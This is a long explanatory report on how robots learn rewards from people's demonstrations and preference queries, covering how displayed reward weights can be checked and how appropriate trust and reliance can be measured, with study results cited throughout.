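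Their movements fit these reports. With an explanation, participants differed more from one another on the features the robot had not named, as would be expected if they had stopped watching those features. But they also differed more on the feature it had named. For example, when the robot was unclear about people, the standard deviation of the distance from the person was 0.099 with an explanation and 0.022 without guidance. Some participants took the robot's uncertainty as a request to show a safe working distance and moved the arm closer to the person than they otherwise would have, while others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. The average distance was almost the same in both conditions (0.418 with an explanation and 0.412 without).

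People can tell from the name "distance to the laptop" what to think about, but not what kind of answer the robot needs. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the behaviour alongside the feature's name. The robot could also ask whether the feature matters at all before asking for demonstrations, but they leave this for future work. Under the current method, someone who doesn't care how close the arm gets to the laptop has to show this by guiding the arm past it three more times.

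Workload did not differ significantly between conditions (p = .480), probably because participants had to guide the same arm through the same task every time. They disagreed about which condition they preferred. Some liked having one thing to concentrate on. Others found it easier to correct a path they had just seen, and one felt that knowing what the robot was uncertain about made the demonstration harder to plan.

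### Asking for a choice instead of a demonstration

If the robot asks for another demonstration, the person has to try again to show everything at once, which they have already struggled to do. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues had the robot ask preference queries instead, so the person only has to watch two trajectories and pick one.

A robot usually chooses such queries by calculating how much it expects to learn from the answer. Suppose half of the weights it considers plausible give a 90 per cent probability that the person will choose trajectory A, and the other half give the same probability for B. The answer would then provide about 0.53 bits of information, out of a maximum of one. If all the plausible weights give A the same probability, the answer provides no information about the weights, because either choice would fit all of them equally well.

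This calculation works badly if the robot's starting belief is confidently wrong. Careless demonstrations can produce a belief that the laptop weight is close to zero, with little uncertainty. The calculation then assigns little value to questions about the laptop, and the robot uses its early queries to correct the mistake or ask about something else. Merker and colleagues therefore edit the belief before the first query, using the same diagnosis as before, and call the result an informed prior. The figures below are illustrative and give the uncertainty in each weight as a standard deviation.

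| Feature | Diagnosis | Belief after the demonstrations | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | Well taught | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.05 |
| Distance from the laptop | Unclear | 0.02 ± 0.05 | All values equally likely |
| Distance from the apple | Irrelevant | 0.15 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.05 |

The robot keeps what it learned about uprightness and discards what it learned about the laptop. It also moves the apple's reward weight towards zero, since any link between the apple and the demonstrations is probably a coincidence. A language model judges the apple's relevance ten times, and the robot moves the weight less if the judgements disagree. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the laptop, so the ordinary calculation favours pairs of trajectories that pass the laptop at different distances.

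The robot can also tell the person that it is uncertain about the laptop and ask them to focus on it when they compare the trajectories. It then interprets the answer as if the person had considered only the laptop. If they choose a trajectory that stays clear of the laptop but tilts the cup, the robot doesn't conclude that they like tilted cups.

In simulations of the coffee task and of an arm carrying a sharp utensil near a stove, rewards learned with the informed prior scored 13.0 per cent higher than those from the standard method after five queries, and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four queries, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

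Another 12 people then answered queries about simulated coffee trajectories. In a 2×2 design, every participant worked with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. They answered ten queries about each of two robots. The teaching had left the laptop feature unclear for one robot and the person feature unclear for the other. Both the prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < .001 for each). Either one alone was better than neither, with no detectable difference between them (p = .976), and using both improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate improvements (p = .002).

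This result is much clearer than the one from May, but it leaves a similar question open. An explanation changes what the person hears, how the robot interprets the answer and which query it picks next. The study had no condition in which people heard the explanation but the robot interpreted answers and picked queries as usual, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from people's attention and how much from the robot's calculations.

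The evidence that explanations helped the participants themselves is more direct. Participants found queries with explanations easier to answer (p = .002) and the purpose of those queries easier to understand (p = .026). Average workload was about 17 out of 100 with explanations and 25 without (p = .002), while the prior made no difference to workload. Explanations did not significantly increase participants' sense that the queries covered what mattered in the task. Participants' rankings of the four versions also did not differ significantly (p = .231), although both versions with explanations had better average ranks. One participant liked weighing up the features without help, and another was unsure how much priority to give the feature named in the explanation.

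Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with those in the May study who had guided the arm after hearing an explanation. Queries were far less physically demanding (3.8 compared with 31.7, p = .002). Overall workload scores were 17.4 and 24.2, but this difference was not significant with groups of this size.

### Wrong diagnoses and questions that go on too long

Neither study tested whether a robot can find the feature that a real person has neglected. The explanations were always right because the researchers had decided in advance which feature would be unclear. In the October study, participants gave no demonstrations. A simulated demonstrator had done the careless teaching, and the robot received the correct diagnosis. The original reason for asking was to tell indifference from neglect, but participants in both studies heard the four correct objectives before every condition,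 so none of them could be indifferent to the laptop.

A wrong diagnosis could do more harm than a wasted question. Suppose the person neglected the laptop, but the robot decides that uprightness is unclear. When it asks about uprightness, the person concentrates on the cup and neglects everything else even more, as many participants did in May. The robot assumes the person was attending to the laptop when they produced the original laptop distances, so it concludes that they don't mind how close the coffee gets to the laptop. Every step of the method makes it more confident in that conclusion.

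The October simulations measured a milder version of this problem. The robot sometimes flagged as unclear a feature that the demonstrations had taught well, such as height above the table, and discarded good information about that feature's weight. Before the first query, it performed worse than it did with a perfect diagnosis, and it recovered only after enough answers had replaced the discarded information. Only a study in which the robot sometimes names the wrong feature could show how real people respond.

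Even correct questions can make the reward worse if they stay on one feature for too long. In simulations with a single unclear feature, using the informed prior together with explanations improved the reward over the first few queries, but then it got worse. This happens because the robot keeps the sum of the squared weights at or below 1. Suppose uprightness has a weight of 0.60 and closeness to the table 0.30. If answer after answer favours the path farther from the laptop, the laptop weight might climb to 0.90. The other two would then have to shrink to about 0.39 and 0.19 to stay within the limit. The robot would accept more tilt to avoid the laptop, although nobody had said anything about tilt.

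The answers can't correct this, because the robot has asked people to ignore the cup. The answers show that a person wants to avoid the laptop, but not what that person would give up to do so. Merker and colleagues suggest adding more features to the explanation as the unclear one becomes settled. They have not tested when to do this, or whether the changing instructions would confuse people.

The simulation and user study results also differ on one point. In simulation, a robot that gave explanations without the informed prior eventually levelled off at a lower performance than one that explained nothing. Real participants did better with explanations, even without the informed prior. They may have stopped before the harm appeared, since they answered only ten queries per task. Real people may also need the guidance more, because a simulated person weighs all the features correctly at every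 query without an explanation, and a real person may not.

### Interpreting vague instructions and designing better scenes

A robot can sometimes resolve an unclear feature without asking a question. In *Masked IRL*, a person gives a demonstration along with an instruction that may be vague, such as "Stay away". A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends around a laptop, the model completes the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop".

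In a test with six simple preferences, the model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. Using the model spares the person a question, but nobody checks its answer. The wider system needed up to 4.7 times less data than an earlier method that also learned from language. The tests on a real robot used demonstrations from two experts, so they provide little evidence of how well the system handles careless teaching.

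*Masked IRL* also depends on the demonstration or the instruction giving some sign of what the person wants. If someone says "Stay away from the person" and carries the cup past the laptop at varying distances, the system trains its reward to ignore the laptop. Merker and colleagues' robot would respond to the same variation by asking about the laptop. The approaches could be combined so that the robot asks only when the instruction and the demonstration leave a relevant feature unclear, but neither paper tests this.

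*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) deals with scenes that can't reveal a preference. If the laptop is always out of the way, no comparison between two trajectories will show how much the person cares about it. The system invents scenes for its preference queries, for example by moving the objects on a simulated table. In each scene, it samples a varied set of plausible weights, plans the best trajectory for each and picks the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It then searches for the scene whose best pair would be most informative.

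Twenty-five people answered six queries for each of two tasks. A robot arm had to avoid passing over electronics, and a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. Tung and colleagues measured how well the learned reward correlated with the true one. For the arm, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random trajectories in random scenes, and 0.51 with a method that stayed in one scene and planned from its current best guess. For the delivery robot, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, in the same order. All the differences were significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. Participants also reported less mental workload with CRED and found its trajectories easier to compare.

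CRED starts out treating all weights as equally likely and doesn't tell people which feature a query is about. Starting it from an informed prior instead might solve a problem that Merker and colleagues ran into with a real robot arm carrying a knife past a stove and a cat. Their robot picked its queries from a fixed collection of trajectories, few of which stayed clear of both the stove and the cat, so it had few ways to ask how people wanted to balance the two. A system that could move the stove would have more ways to ask, but searching over scenes as well as trajectories takes much more computation.

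### What people conclude from the questions

The most informative queries can mislead people about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* describes a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative query shows one low path that ends at the stack and one high path that misses it. The answer settles how high to carry the dishes, but anyone watching would think the robot still didn't know where to stack them.

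The study scores each possible query on how much the robot would learn from the answer and how accurately a viewer would infer what the robot already knows. To test this, the researchers let a robot learn which shelf to use and where on the shelf to put a cup, but secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. Ten people each answered 12 queries chosen using both criteria and 12 chosen only for how much the robot would learn. With the queries chosen only for learning, they were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences. With the queries chosen using both criteria, they correctly recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup (p < .001).

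Merker and colleagues' robot also picks its queries by how much it would learn from them, so its trajectories could mislead people in the same way. Its spoken explanation may prevent this by naming the feature it is asking about. However, participants only rated how well they understood the queries' purpose. They did not have to say what the robot had and had not learned, so nobody could check whether their understanding was correct.

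Neither of the Merker studies measured trust or reliance, nor did Tung and colleagues. *Here's What I've Learned* came closer, because in another task participants chose when to stop teaching and deploy the robot. If a robot reports that it is uncertain about the laptop, its user might sensibly watch it closely near the laptop. But the user might also assume that the robot is certain about everything else, and stop watching when it carries the cup past a person, even if the demonstrations had neglected people and the diagnosis had missed that gap.

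## Checking that the displayed reward governs the robot

A user can read the laptop weight and correct it, but the screen can't show whether the displayed weights determine how the arm moves. They might not if two features always changed together during teaching, if the reward contains terms that cancel out, if a feature doesn't measure what its name suggests, or if the software that moves the arm doesn't follow the reward. Developers can test for each fault before anyone sees the display.

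### Features that always change together

Suppose the laptop was at the edge of the table in every demonstration, and the robot has one feature for distance from the laptop and another for distance from the edge. Any path that stayed away from one also stayed away from the other, so the demonstrations can't show which one the person cared about.

The table below compares a path along the edge with a path across the middle, counting only distance from the laptop and distance from the edge. During teaching, both distances are 0.2 for the edge path and 0.9 for the middle path. Then someone moves the laptop to the middle of the tabletop. The edge path is now 0.9 from the laptop and 0.2 from the edge, and the middle path is 0.2 from the laptop and 0.9 from the edge.

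| Laptop weight | Edge weight | Laptop at the edge: edge path, middle path | Laptop in the middle: edge path, middle path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.06, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.06, 0.27 | 0.06, 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06, 0.27 | 0.17, 0.17 |

All three pairs of weights fit the teaching equally well. Once the laptop moves, a robot with the first pair avoids it, a robot with the second carries coffee straight over it, and a robot with the third has no preference. Learning from pushes would tend to produce the third pair if the weights started equal, because the basic update rule changes two weights equally whenever their feature totals change equally. Someone reading the display would see two moderate weights and no sign of a problem. A search for neglected features wouldn't help either, since a careful teacher would keep both distances steady.

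*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and compares it with a known failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Programs trained on the game can learn to run to the right rather than seek the coin.

More teaching of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports three benchmark tasks in which rewards learned from large numbers of preferences had high test accuracy but led to poor behaviour when a program optimised them. All three pairs of weights would likewise score perfectly on a test set drawn from tables with the laptop at the edge.

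To check the displayed reward, a developer can calculate how strongly each pair of feature totals correlates across the teaching data, then design a table for each strongly correlated pair where the correlation does not hold. The robot shows its planned path on that table, and the teacher says whether it is right. The scene-designing method of Tung and colleagues could find such tables automatically. However, the developer can only calculate correlations between features the robot has. If the laptop always stood beside a lamp and the robot has no lamp feature, the developer has to think of moving the lamp.

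### Terms that cancel out

Two rewards can look very different and still favour the same behaviour. The best-known case is reward shaping, in which a designer adds hints to help a program learn, such as a bonus for each step towards the goal. The designer chooses a function P, called a potential, that gives every state a value. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the shaped reward is

R′ = R + γP(s′) − P(s)

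The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward received after t steps counts γᵗ times as much as one received immediately. Over a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the added terms are

[γP(s₁) − P(s₀)] + γ[γP(s₂) − P(s₁)] + γ²[γP(s₃) − P(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γP(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The terms for the other intermediate states cancel in the same way, which leaves only γⁿP(sₙ) − P(s₀). All the trajectories the robot chooses between start in the same state, so they share the same P(s₀). The other term is zero if the designer sets P to zero at the end of the task. Shaping then changes every trajectory's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which trajectory is best.

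In the coffee task, let γ be 1 and let P be 1 at the start, 5 above the laptop, 2 beside it and 0 at the end. Route A gains 4 when the arm moves over the laptop and loses 5 when it moves on. Route B gains 1 and loses 2. Shaping therefore lowers both totals by 1, from 0.80 and 0.75 to −0.20 and −0.25, and the robot prefers route A by 0.05 with or without it. But someone looking at a map of the shaped reward would see a bonus of 4 for moving over the laptop, and would reasonably but wrongly think the bonus was why the coffee went there.

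Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed removing such clutter before anyone looks at the reward. Their method searches for the potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible and displays the result. They tried two definitions of simple. One favours rewards that are close to zero in most places, so a reader has few places to look, and the other favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The method only needs to compute the reward, so it also works when the reward is a neural network.

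Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a grid of 100 squares with a reward of 1 at a single goal square. Adding shaping made the heat map hard to read, and the method recovered something close to the original. It did less well on rewards that programs had learned from simulated demonstrations and preferences, which still looked noisy afterwards. In mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the simplified rewards were clearly easier to read but kept some noise. They think this noise probably comes from real errors in the learned reward, since shaping can't remove a mistake that affects behaviour. They judged readability from the plots and did not test it with readers.

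The derivation also gives developers a way to check a simplified display. They score a varied set of trajectories with both the original reward and the displayed one. For trajectories with the same start, end and number of steps, the two scores should differ by a constant amount, which is 1 in the coffee example. If the difference varies, the simplification has changed what the robot prefers.

All this assumes that the robot finds the best trajectory. A planner that looks only one step ahead would include the bonus of 4 for moving over the laptop but leave out the loss of 5 that follows. Jenner and Gleave similarly warn that programs that learn by trial and error may behave differently under two rewards that are equivalent in theory. The developer therefore has to test behaviour with the reward the robot uses, even if users see a simpler one.

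### Features that measure something else

The screen may show "distance from the laptop" while the network behind that label measures something else that coincided with distance during training. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a clear case of this in a small grid world. A goal block appeared in one of two corners, and an agent earned 1 point for reaching and covering it. They trained a network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move. The network was given the correct reward for every example, which is much easier than learning from people.

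A saliency map, like those in the tank experiment, showed that the network depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Applying the true rule would have required the earlier image, which showed where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was detecting whether any goal was visible, because the agent hides the goal when it covers it.

They tested the guess with images that would not occur in normal play. With no goal on the grid, the network gave a reward close to 1, as if the agent had just reached a goal. With two goals, one of which the agent had reached, it gave a reward close to 0. With many goals, the reward was strongly negative. The label "goal reached" was therefore wrong, even though it would have matched the network's output throughout training. A household robot could have a similar fault. If its camera looks down from the ceiling, an arm directly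 above the laptop hides the laptop from view, and a network trained on other positions might give the same output as it would with no laptop nearby.

Michaud and colleagues also found that a wrong reward can produce good behaviour. Agents trained on the network's reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one, even on a grid with two goals where the network's outputs were badly wrong. So a robot's good behaviour doesn't prove that the labels on its display are right. The error would matter if the grid contained an object that made all the goals disappear, because the network would then reward the agent for going to that object.

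Large modern reward models have the same weakness. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, studied Robometer, a network that estimates a robot's progress on a task from video, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a cup-stacking task that started with some cups already stacked, Robometer gave a score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved any of them. In a pouring task, it reached 0.77 on a failed attempt just because the cup was moving, while a human judge gave the attempt 0.4.

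The researchers then used these scores to train a policy, a program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. The policy stacked the cups in 45 per cent of 20 trials before this training and only 5 per cent after it, although the training also used a person's judgement of which attempts had succeeded. Adapting Robometer with examples of failure raised average success over three tasks from 40 per cent with the original scores to between 60 and 73 per cent, depending on where the examples came from.

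Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also asked whether tests on recorded attempts could have predicted these results. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, how well a reward ranked the recordings correlated only weakly with how well the robot later performed, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.40, p = .139). Only the original reward for stacking cups did badly both on the recordings and on the robot. Tests on recordings therefore seem able to reveal a broken reward, but with so few combinations there is no good evidence that they can identify the best of several decent ones.

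A developer can test a named feature by changing one thing at a time, which serves the same purpose as the hand-made images. The developer can move the laptop or the arm while holding the other still, take the laptop away, add a second one, cover it with a towel or replace it with a book of the same size. The feature's value should change when its name implies that it should and stay constant otherwise. A feature written as code needs these tests too. The formula max(0.3 − d, 0) is readable, but d may come from an object detector that mistakes the book for a laptop.

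### Planners and policies that fall short of the reward

Suppose the laptop weight is 0.3, every feature is correct, and the arm still takes route A over the laptop. Route B has the higher reward, 0.93 against 0.84, but many planners improve a path through small changes and stop when no small change helps. If every path between the two routes scores worse than route A, such a planner starting from route A won't reach route B. A user who reads the display would probably raise the laptop weight, which could distort the robot's behaviour on other tables without fixing the fault.

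A developer can find this problem by running a slower, more thorough search on the same scene and comparing rewards. Here the robot's path earns 0.09 less reward than the one the thorough search finds. If the thorough search also returned route A, the fault would lie in the reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that watching behaviour alone can't show whether the fault is in the reward or in the robot's search.

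Developers can test more directly whether the displayed reward controls the robot by changing a weight. They choose a table layout where the best route with a laptop weight of 0 differs from the best route with a weight of 0.5, then run the robot with each weight. If the arm takes the same path both times, the weight isn't controlling it, however well the display matched its earlier behaviour. This will happen with any robot whose developers trained a policy on a reward and then froze it, because editing the weight has no effect until they retrain the policy.

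### Robots that don't consult a reward while acting

The strongest objection to readable rewards is that many current robots have no reward to display. They run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Developers train many of these models to imitate recorded demonstrations. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that such a model does not represent the consequences of its actions and cannot abstain from acting. If a company displayed a reward weight for laptops on the screen of one of these robots, the number would not correspond to anything controlling the arm.

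It is hard for an outsider to know what part a reward plays in Google DeepMind's robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest robot model in November as a vision-language-action model. That term describes the model's inputs and outputs, so the model could have been trained with or without a reward. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), published in July, gave more detail about the previous version. One model produces the movements, and a second, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the steps, tracks progress and can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. The post does not mention a reward for either model, though Google DeepMind may have used one in training.

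A version of the model that runs on the robot itself was trained on images, text, and robot sensor and action data (Google DeepMind, 2026). For the 2025 version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommended adding separate low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force. On a robot built this way, the learned policy, the reasoning model or the collision controller could make the arm swerve around a laptop, and a list of reward weights would leave out all three.

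A company could still fit a weighted sum to recordings of such a robot and display the result. The sum would summarise past behaviour, subject to the ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified. It might predict the robot's next trip across a familiar table quite well, but editing it wouldn't change the robot. A user who didn't know this might raise the laptop weight and stop watching the robot.

Some developers do use rewards with these models. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, describe two ways of doing it. In post-training, which follows the initial imitation, developers adjust the policy's parameters, φ, to increase the expected reward:

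φ* = argmax over φ of E[R(o; c)]

Here c is the instruction, o is what the robot's cameras record during an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and argmax means the choice that makes this average largest. Tian and colleagues cite π*0.6, a 2025 model that learns from experience, as an example. The other way leaves the parameters alone. The robot draws several proposed movements, a¹ to aᴷ, from the policy and carries out the one with the highest expected reward:

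a* = argmax over a¹, …, aᴷ of E[R(o; c)]

Post-training uses the reward only before the robot arrives in a kitchen, but when the robot uses the reward to choose among proposals, the reward affects every movement.

### What a readable reward could still do

The coffee reward would remain mostly useful if the robot used it to choose among the large policy's proposals. The policy would supply the skill of carrying a cup, the weighted sum would select a proposal, and raising the laptop weight would affect the next choice. But the robot could only choose from what the policy proposes. If 95 per cent of proposals pass over the laptop and each is independent, ten proposals would include at least one safe path 40 per cent of the time, and 50 would include one 92 per cent of the time.

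The robot also has to predict the outcome of each proposal. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* cites planning times of 16 seconds per action for one system that predicts outcomes and about four minutes for another, far too slow for an arm in motion. A simple feature such as distance from the laptop avoids most of this delay, because the robot can calculate it from its hand's planned positions. Predicting whether the coffee will spill is much harder.

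An explicit rule can also change a proposal instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a method that checks collision constraints while the policy is still generating a trajectory, and makes the smallest correction that satisfies them. The method checks the whole trajectory because filters that check only the next action often cause long detours or leave the robot stuck. A user could read a rule like "keep the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop" and rely on it to limit how the robot moves, provided the robot locates the laptop correctly. But a constraint, unlike a weight, can't express that someone would accept 25 centimetres to keep the cup level.

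Using a readable reward in post-training gives the user much less control. An edit takes effect only after more training, and the policy may not follow the reward closely even then. In the experiments by Thiruvenkadam and colleagues, training only steered the random input from which the large policy generates movements and left the policy itself unchanged. A display for such a robot should label the weights as the ones its developers used in training, so that nobody mistakes them for settings.

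The most modest use of a displayed reward is to audit recordings. A program can compute how close the cup came to the laptop on each of a thousand trips and flag every trip where it came within 30 centimetres. The result holds no matter what was controlling the arm, because it describes only what the arm did.

Large reward models can be used to check a robot's behaviour without anyone listing features for them, but they often rank its attempts differently from people. Tian and colleagues compared three of these models with people's rankings of real robot attempts. The models put two attempts in the same order as people did 72 to 77 per cent of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent of the time for using tools, where guessing gives 50. In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all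 three models still gave high rewards. A readable term for contact with the bowl would have caught this, if someone had thought to include it and the robot could detect the contact.

Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mostly of successes because researchers tend to filter failures out. They added examples of failure to the prompt of one of the models, which uses GPT-5. Written descriptions made little difference, but adding videos improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10 per cent even on the hardest tasks. These examples came from the tasks used in the test, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that the same method hardly responded to examples of failure, but they used the older GPT-4o and gave each attempt a single overall score.

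Training on more failures doesn't always help, either. When Thiruvenkadam and colleagues retrained Robometer on ten of the policy's own attempts per task, it ranked recordings better, but with twenty it ranked them worse than with none. Training also ran longer with more data, so they can't tell whether the extra data or the longer training caused the decline.

Tian and colleagues consider the alternative of writing rewards as explicit, checkable rules. They accept that such rules are easier to debug and need less data, but note that the rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world. They expect the two approaches to complement each other. Testing readable features also requires examples of bad behaviour. If every recorded trip ended with a full cup, the recordings can't show whether the feature called "spilling" responds to a spill.

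### Checks to complete before showing the display

Developers should start with the test whose failure would make the others pointless:

1. Change each weight on a table where the change ought to alter the route, and confirm that it does. If it doesn't, label the display as a summary of past behaviour or a record of training, and offer no controls for editing it.
2. Test every feature against its name by changing one object at a time, and include recordings of failures.
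3. Find the features that rose and fell together during teaching, build scenes that separate them, and ask the person who taught the robot which path is right.
4. Simplify the reward if it contains shaping, and confirm that the displayed and original versions rank the same trajectories in the same order.
5. Run the complete robot, including its safety controllers, on tables it has not seen, and compare its paths with the best ones that a slower search can find.

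Adding a feature, retraining the policy or updating the planner can invalidate any of these results, so the checks need to be repeated after each change.

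## Measuring whether people trust the robot when they should

A robot's display can pass every check while the user still interrupts good trips and lets bad ones continue. Researchers need to measure reliance as well as trust to find out whether a readable reward prevents these mistakes.

### Trust as an attitude and reliance as an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is letting the machine do the task. Trust makes reliance more likely, but factors such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on also affect it. For example, someone may trust the coffee robot but carry the cup themselves because that is quicker, or distrust it but let it continue because they are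 busy at the sink.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See call this misuse. They call the opposite mistake disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

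Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the machine can do, and they describe this match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Suppose the coffee robot succeeds on 95 per cent of trips across a clear table and 35 per cent of trips past a laptop, and makes equal numbers of each. A user who expects it to succeed 65 per cent of the time on any table has good calibration on average but no resolution, because their trust stays the same when the robot's ability changes. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A user with high specificity might trust the robot to keep the cup level but not to avoid the laptop, and become more watchful when someone puts a laptop on the table.

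A readable reward could help most with specificity, because each term concerns one aspect of the robot's behaviour. But it could also raise people's trust without making that trust more appropriate. Lee and See argue that people tend to trust automation when they can understand how it works and it seems able to achieve their goals. A clear list of sensible weights might give that impression even if the robot's camera often fails to find the laptop.

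Questionnaires can also predict the opposite of what people do. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation, and so would be expected to miss more of its failures, caught 53.4 per cent of them, while the comparison group caught 18.7 per cent.

### What one trust rating leaves out

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) showed 50 people a decision tree that imitates a program trained to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree shows the program's rules for choosing actions, not its reward. Participants used the tree to work out the next action in four game situations. Its features had numbers instead of names, so a participant might have to check the value of "Feature 12" without knowing what it measured. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on it at all) to 5 (would fully rely on it).

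The researchers conclude that their method preserves human trust, but the study can't show this because everyone rated the same tree, with no less reliable or harder-to-read version for comparison. An average rating of 4, for example, would be too high for a tree that often failed and too low for one that never did. The tree scored almost exactly as well as the original program, but participants had only traced its rules in four situations and had never depended on it to win a game. Their ratings might instead reflect annoyance with the unnamed features or satisfaction at having followed the rules to an answer.

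### Counting right and wrong decisions

Measuring appropriate reliance starts with sorting the robot's trips into those it would complete properly and those it would not. Researchers can then calculate how often people let the robot act when it is right, and how often they let it act when it is wrong. Ideally the first rate would be 100 per cent and the second zero. A person makes a right decision by relying on a robot that is right or stepping in when it is wrong, so

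share of right decisions = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

where p is the share of trips on which the robot is right, a is the rate of reliance when it is right and b is the rate when it is wrong. The table compares two imaginary groups whose robot is right on half its trips.

| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance when the robot is right | 90% | 80% |
| Reliance when the robot is wrong | 70% | 20% |
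| Reliance overall | 80% | 50% |
| **Right decisions** | **60%** | **80%** |

Group one relies on the robot more overall, but it lets the robot act on 70 per cent of the trips that go wrong. Its reliance drops by only 20 percentage points when the robot is about to fail, compared with 60 points for group two. A researcher who measured only overall reliance might wrongly conclude that group one's display had worked better.

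The share of right decisions can be misleading when the robot rarely fails. If the robot is right on 95 per cent of trips and both groups behave as before, group one makes the right decision 87 per cent of the time and group two 80 per cent. Someone who never stepped in would beat both groups, at 95 per cent. Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people rely on the robot when it is right and when it is wrong.

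They also need to consider how bad each kind of mistake is. Over 1,000 trips with that robot, group one would step in needlessly 95 times and miss 35 failures, while group two would step in needlessly 190 times and miss 10. Group two does better overall if a missed failure is more than 3.8 times as bad as a needless interruption. That is surely true when a failure means hot coffee on a laptop, but group one might do better with a robot that sorts socks.

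These measures are difficult to apply in practice because if a person stops the arm, the trip ends and nobody sees whether the coffee would have passed over the laptop. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) avoids this problem in an online search-and-rescue game. A person and a robot search different parts of a building for targets worth either 100 points or −100. At the end of each round, the person decides, without seeing the robot's findings, whether to accept them. Accepting adds the robot's points to the team's score but stops the person from searching the same area again. The game then reveals what the robot found, so researchers can tell whether the person was right to accept or discard it. With a robot arm, they could get the same information by simulating the rest of the trip after the person steps in.

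### The closest evidence from robots

A brief search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to a readable or an unreadable robot reward and compared how much they relied on the robot with how reliable it was. The search-and-rescue game was the closest match, but its players don't see the robot's reward. They see cues designed to adjust their trust. Three other studies each cover part of the question.

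Of the three, only the study by Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, used a physical robot. Participants steered a Kinova arm with a game controller while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm's movement was a blend of the two:

u = (1 − α)·u_h + α·u_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the robot's, and α grows as the robot becomes more confident in its guess. If α is 0.6 and the person steers left at full strength (−1) while the robot steers right (+1), the combined command is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = +0.2. The arm drifts right, and if the person can't see the robot's guess, they may not know why.

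Twenty-five people each tried six conditions in two tasks, shelving groceries and sorting recycling. In one condition, they controlled the arm without help. In another, the robot helped but did not reveal its guess. In the other four, it revealed its guess on a screen or by voice, giving either the most likely object alone or several candidates with its confidence in each.

All four displays increased the share of time in which the robot's guess matched the person's goal (p < .05) and reduced what Belsare and colleagues call corrective inputs (p < .01). Measuring only trust would have missed most of this benefit, because trust, which participants rated on a seven-point scale, rose significantly with only one display in one task. In the recycling task, it averaged 5.52 when the screen showed only the most likely object and 4.56 when the robot revealed nothing (p = .033 after correction for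 multiple comparisons).

The study by Belsare and colleagues can't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. It counted corrective inputs as the number of times the robot's guess about the person's goal changed, because only the person's steering could change it. The count therefore includes both steering that corrected a wrong guess and wobbles that disturbed a right one. The controller was also identical in every condition where the robot helped, so the study did not compare a reliable robot with an unreliable one. The robot's guess was sometimes wrong, however, and the researchers recorded both the guess and the joystick throughout. They could use these recordings to check whether people resisted the robot more when it was wrong, but they do not report this. The display showed the robot's guess about the goal, not a reward.

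Reliability did vary in *Assessing Policy Updates*, published in October 2025. The study tested whether people can tell if their own feedback has improved an agent, a simulated character that collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, the 280 people in the analysis watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then replaced it with the agent from a ready-made set that best matched the corrections. Some of these updates improved the agent and others made it worse.

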